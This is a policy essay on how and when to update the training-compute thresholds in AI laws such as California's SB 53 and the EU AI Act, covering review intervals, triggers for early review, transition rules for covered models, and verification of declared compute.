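Developers can cope with frequent changes more easily than with unpredictable ones. Training a large model takes months, and a company needs to know beforehand which duties will apply. LawAI argues in its comments that periodic reviews, set procedures and consistent timelines would limit uncertainty. The EU's procedure gives developers at least three months' notice once the Commission has adopted an act, but nobody knows when the Commission will start the procedure. SB 53 sets an annual date for the recommendations but doesn't guarantee that the Legislature will act on them.

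Letting the executive set the threshold does not guarantee that it will be updated quickly or stay in force. Under the 2023 executive order, Commerce never completed its first update, and a new president abolished the whole scheme on his first day in office, which would have been harder if the number had been in a statute.

The threshold also determines who has legal duties, which is a good reason for elected representatives to control it, but they don't have to vote on every adjustment. A legislature could state the threshold's purpose, set a minimum and a maximum, and let an agency adjust the number between them. The July draft of SB 53 did part of this by allowing the Attorney General to cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have let the Department of Commerce raise its threshold but not lower it, which is the wrong limit if spending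 slows.

Capping changes to the threshold at threefold a year, in either direction, would be a reasonable compromise. If the trend continued, a threshold that rose threefold a year would fall behind the largest training run by a factor of only 1.5 after one year and 2.25 after two. That would give the legislature time to decide whether to make a larger change.

Elected representatives could also keep a veto over changes to the threshold, as the EU's do. The US Congress could not copy this directly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an agency's decision without passing a law. A federal statute could instead delay each change for three months, giving Congress time to pass a law blocking it.

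Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Becker introduced the bill that would have California adjust its limits on computing every quarter, according to Focal News. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, consider it very possible that the state could pass AI safety legislation early in 2027. Such an urgent bill could include a new compute threshold.

### A review procedure

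The regulator should collect a forecast of each covered model's training compute and, later, the final total. Erben and colleagues propose that providers notify the authorities when they commit the resources for initial training. Forecasts would give the regulator several months' warning of a jump in the compute used for the largest run. The regulator also needs the number of new models above the threshold, test results for leading models below it, and reports of serious incidents involving models above or below the threshold. Developers would submit their totals in confidence, and the regulator would publish only combined figures.

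Twice a year is a sensible interval for collecting this information. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, which suggests that advice in this field goes out of date quickly. The threshold itself could change once a year. If the regulator sets it to be right at the middle of each year and growth stays on trend, it will be too high by a factor of 2.1 at the start of the year and too low by the same factor at the end. Changing it every six months would reduce both errors to a factor of about 1.5, but under the EU's procedure the Commission might have to draft one act while Parliament was still considering the previous one.

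Some events should prompt a review before the yearly date. The cut-offs in the table are judgements, chosen so that ordinary growth does not trigger an early review.

| Observation | Change to consider |
|---|---|
| The largest run grows more than 2.5-fold in six months | Raise the threshold if the aim is to cover the frontier |
| Twice as many new models as planned exceed the threshold, and tests find little danger in them | Raise the threshold |
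| The largest run grows less than 1.5-fold in a year | Cancel any planned increase |
| A model trained with less than half the threshold matches the tests of a model the law was meant to cover | Lower the threshold |
| A leading developer reports that its best models are below the threshold | Lower the threshold |
| A model below the threshold causes a serious incident | Lower the threshold or bring that model under the law individually |

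After an incident, officials should first find out why the law failed to apply. The hack that Pho reported on fell outside SB 53 mainly because of how the law defines harm, and a new compute threshold would not have changed that.

Legislators amending the threshold also have to decide what happens to models already covered. If California's Legislature raised the number to 10^27 and did nothing else, a company whose largest model used 3 × 10^26 operations would stop being a frontier developer under SB 53. It would no longer have to report incidents involving that model, even if millions of people were still using it. The amendment should therefore keep the duties to report incidents and protect weights in place for existing models until tests show that those duties are unnecessary.

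Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would immediately extend the duty to report incidents to models that companies had released years earlier, though companies would owe a release report only for new or substantially modified models. A six-month transition period would give newly covered developers time to set up a reporting system. The amendment could also exempt models that nobody offers any more.

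Declared totals need checking, particularly near the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing estimates from the hardware and parameter methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. A 30 percent error matters only for models within about 30 percent of the threshold. If 15 new models a year fall within each order of magnitude of compute, three or four of them would be that close, or perhaps 15 if public databases miss three-quarters of the models at that level. Officials could examine chip records for all of these and for a random sample of the rest.

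The Commission should be able to manage that. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. California is less prepared. It recently passed two laws on AI auditors, but Moses reports that the criteria for approving independent verifiers are not due until May 2027 and the compulsory register of auditors does not start until 2029. The Governor has ordered agencies to speed up work on both. Even so, approved verifiers could not help until the second yearly review.

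Comparing the two methods cannot reveal a training run that a developer never declared. To find one, officials would need information from cloud companies about very large jobs, or from employees. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors, whom legislators removed before the bill passed. An engineer who knows how long a cluster ran but has no safety role would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.
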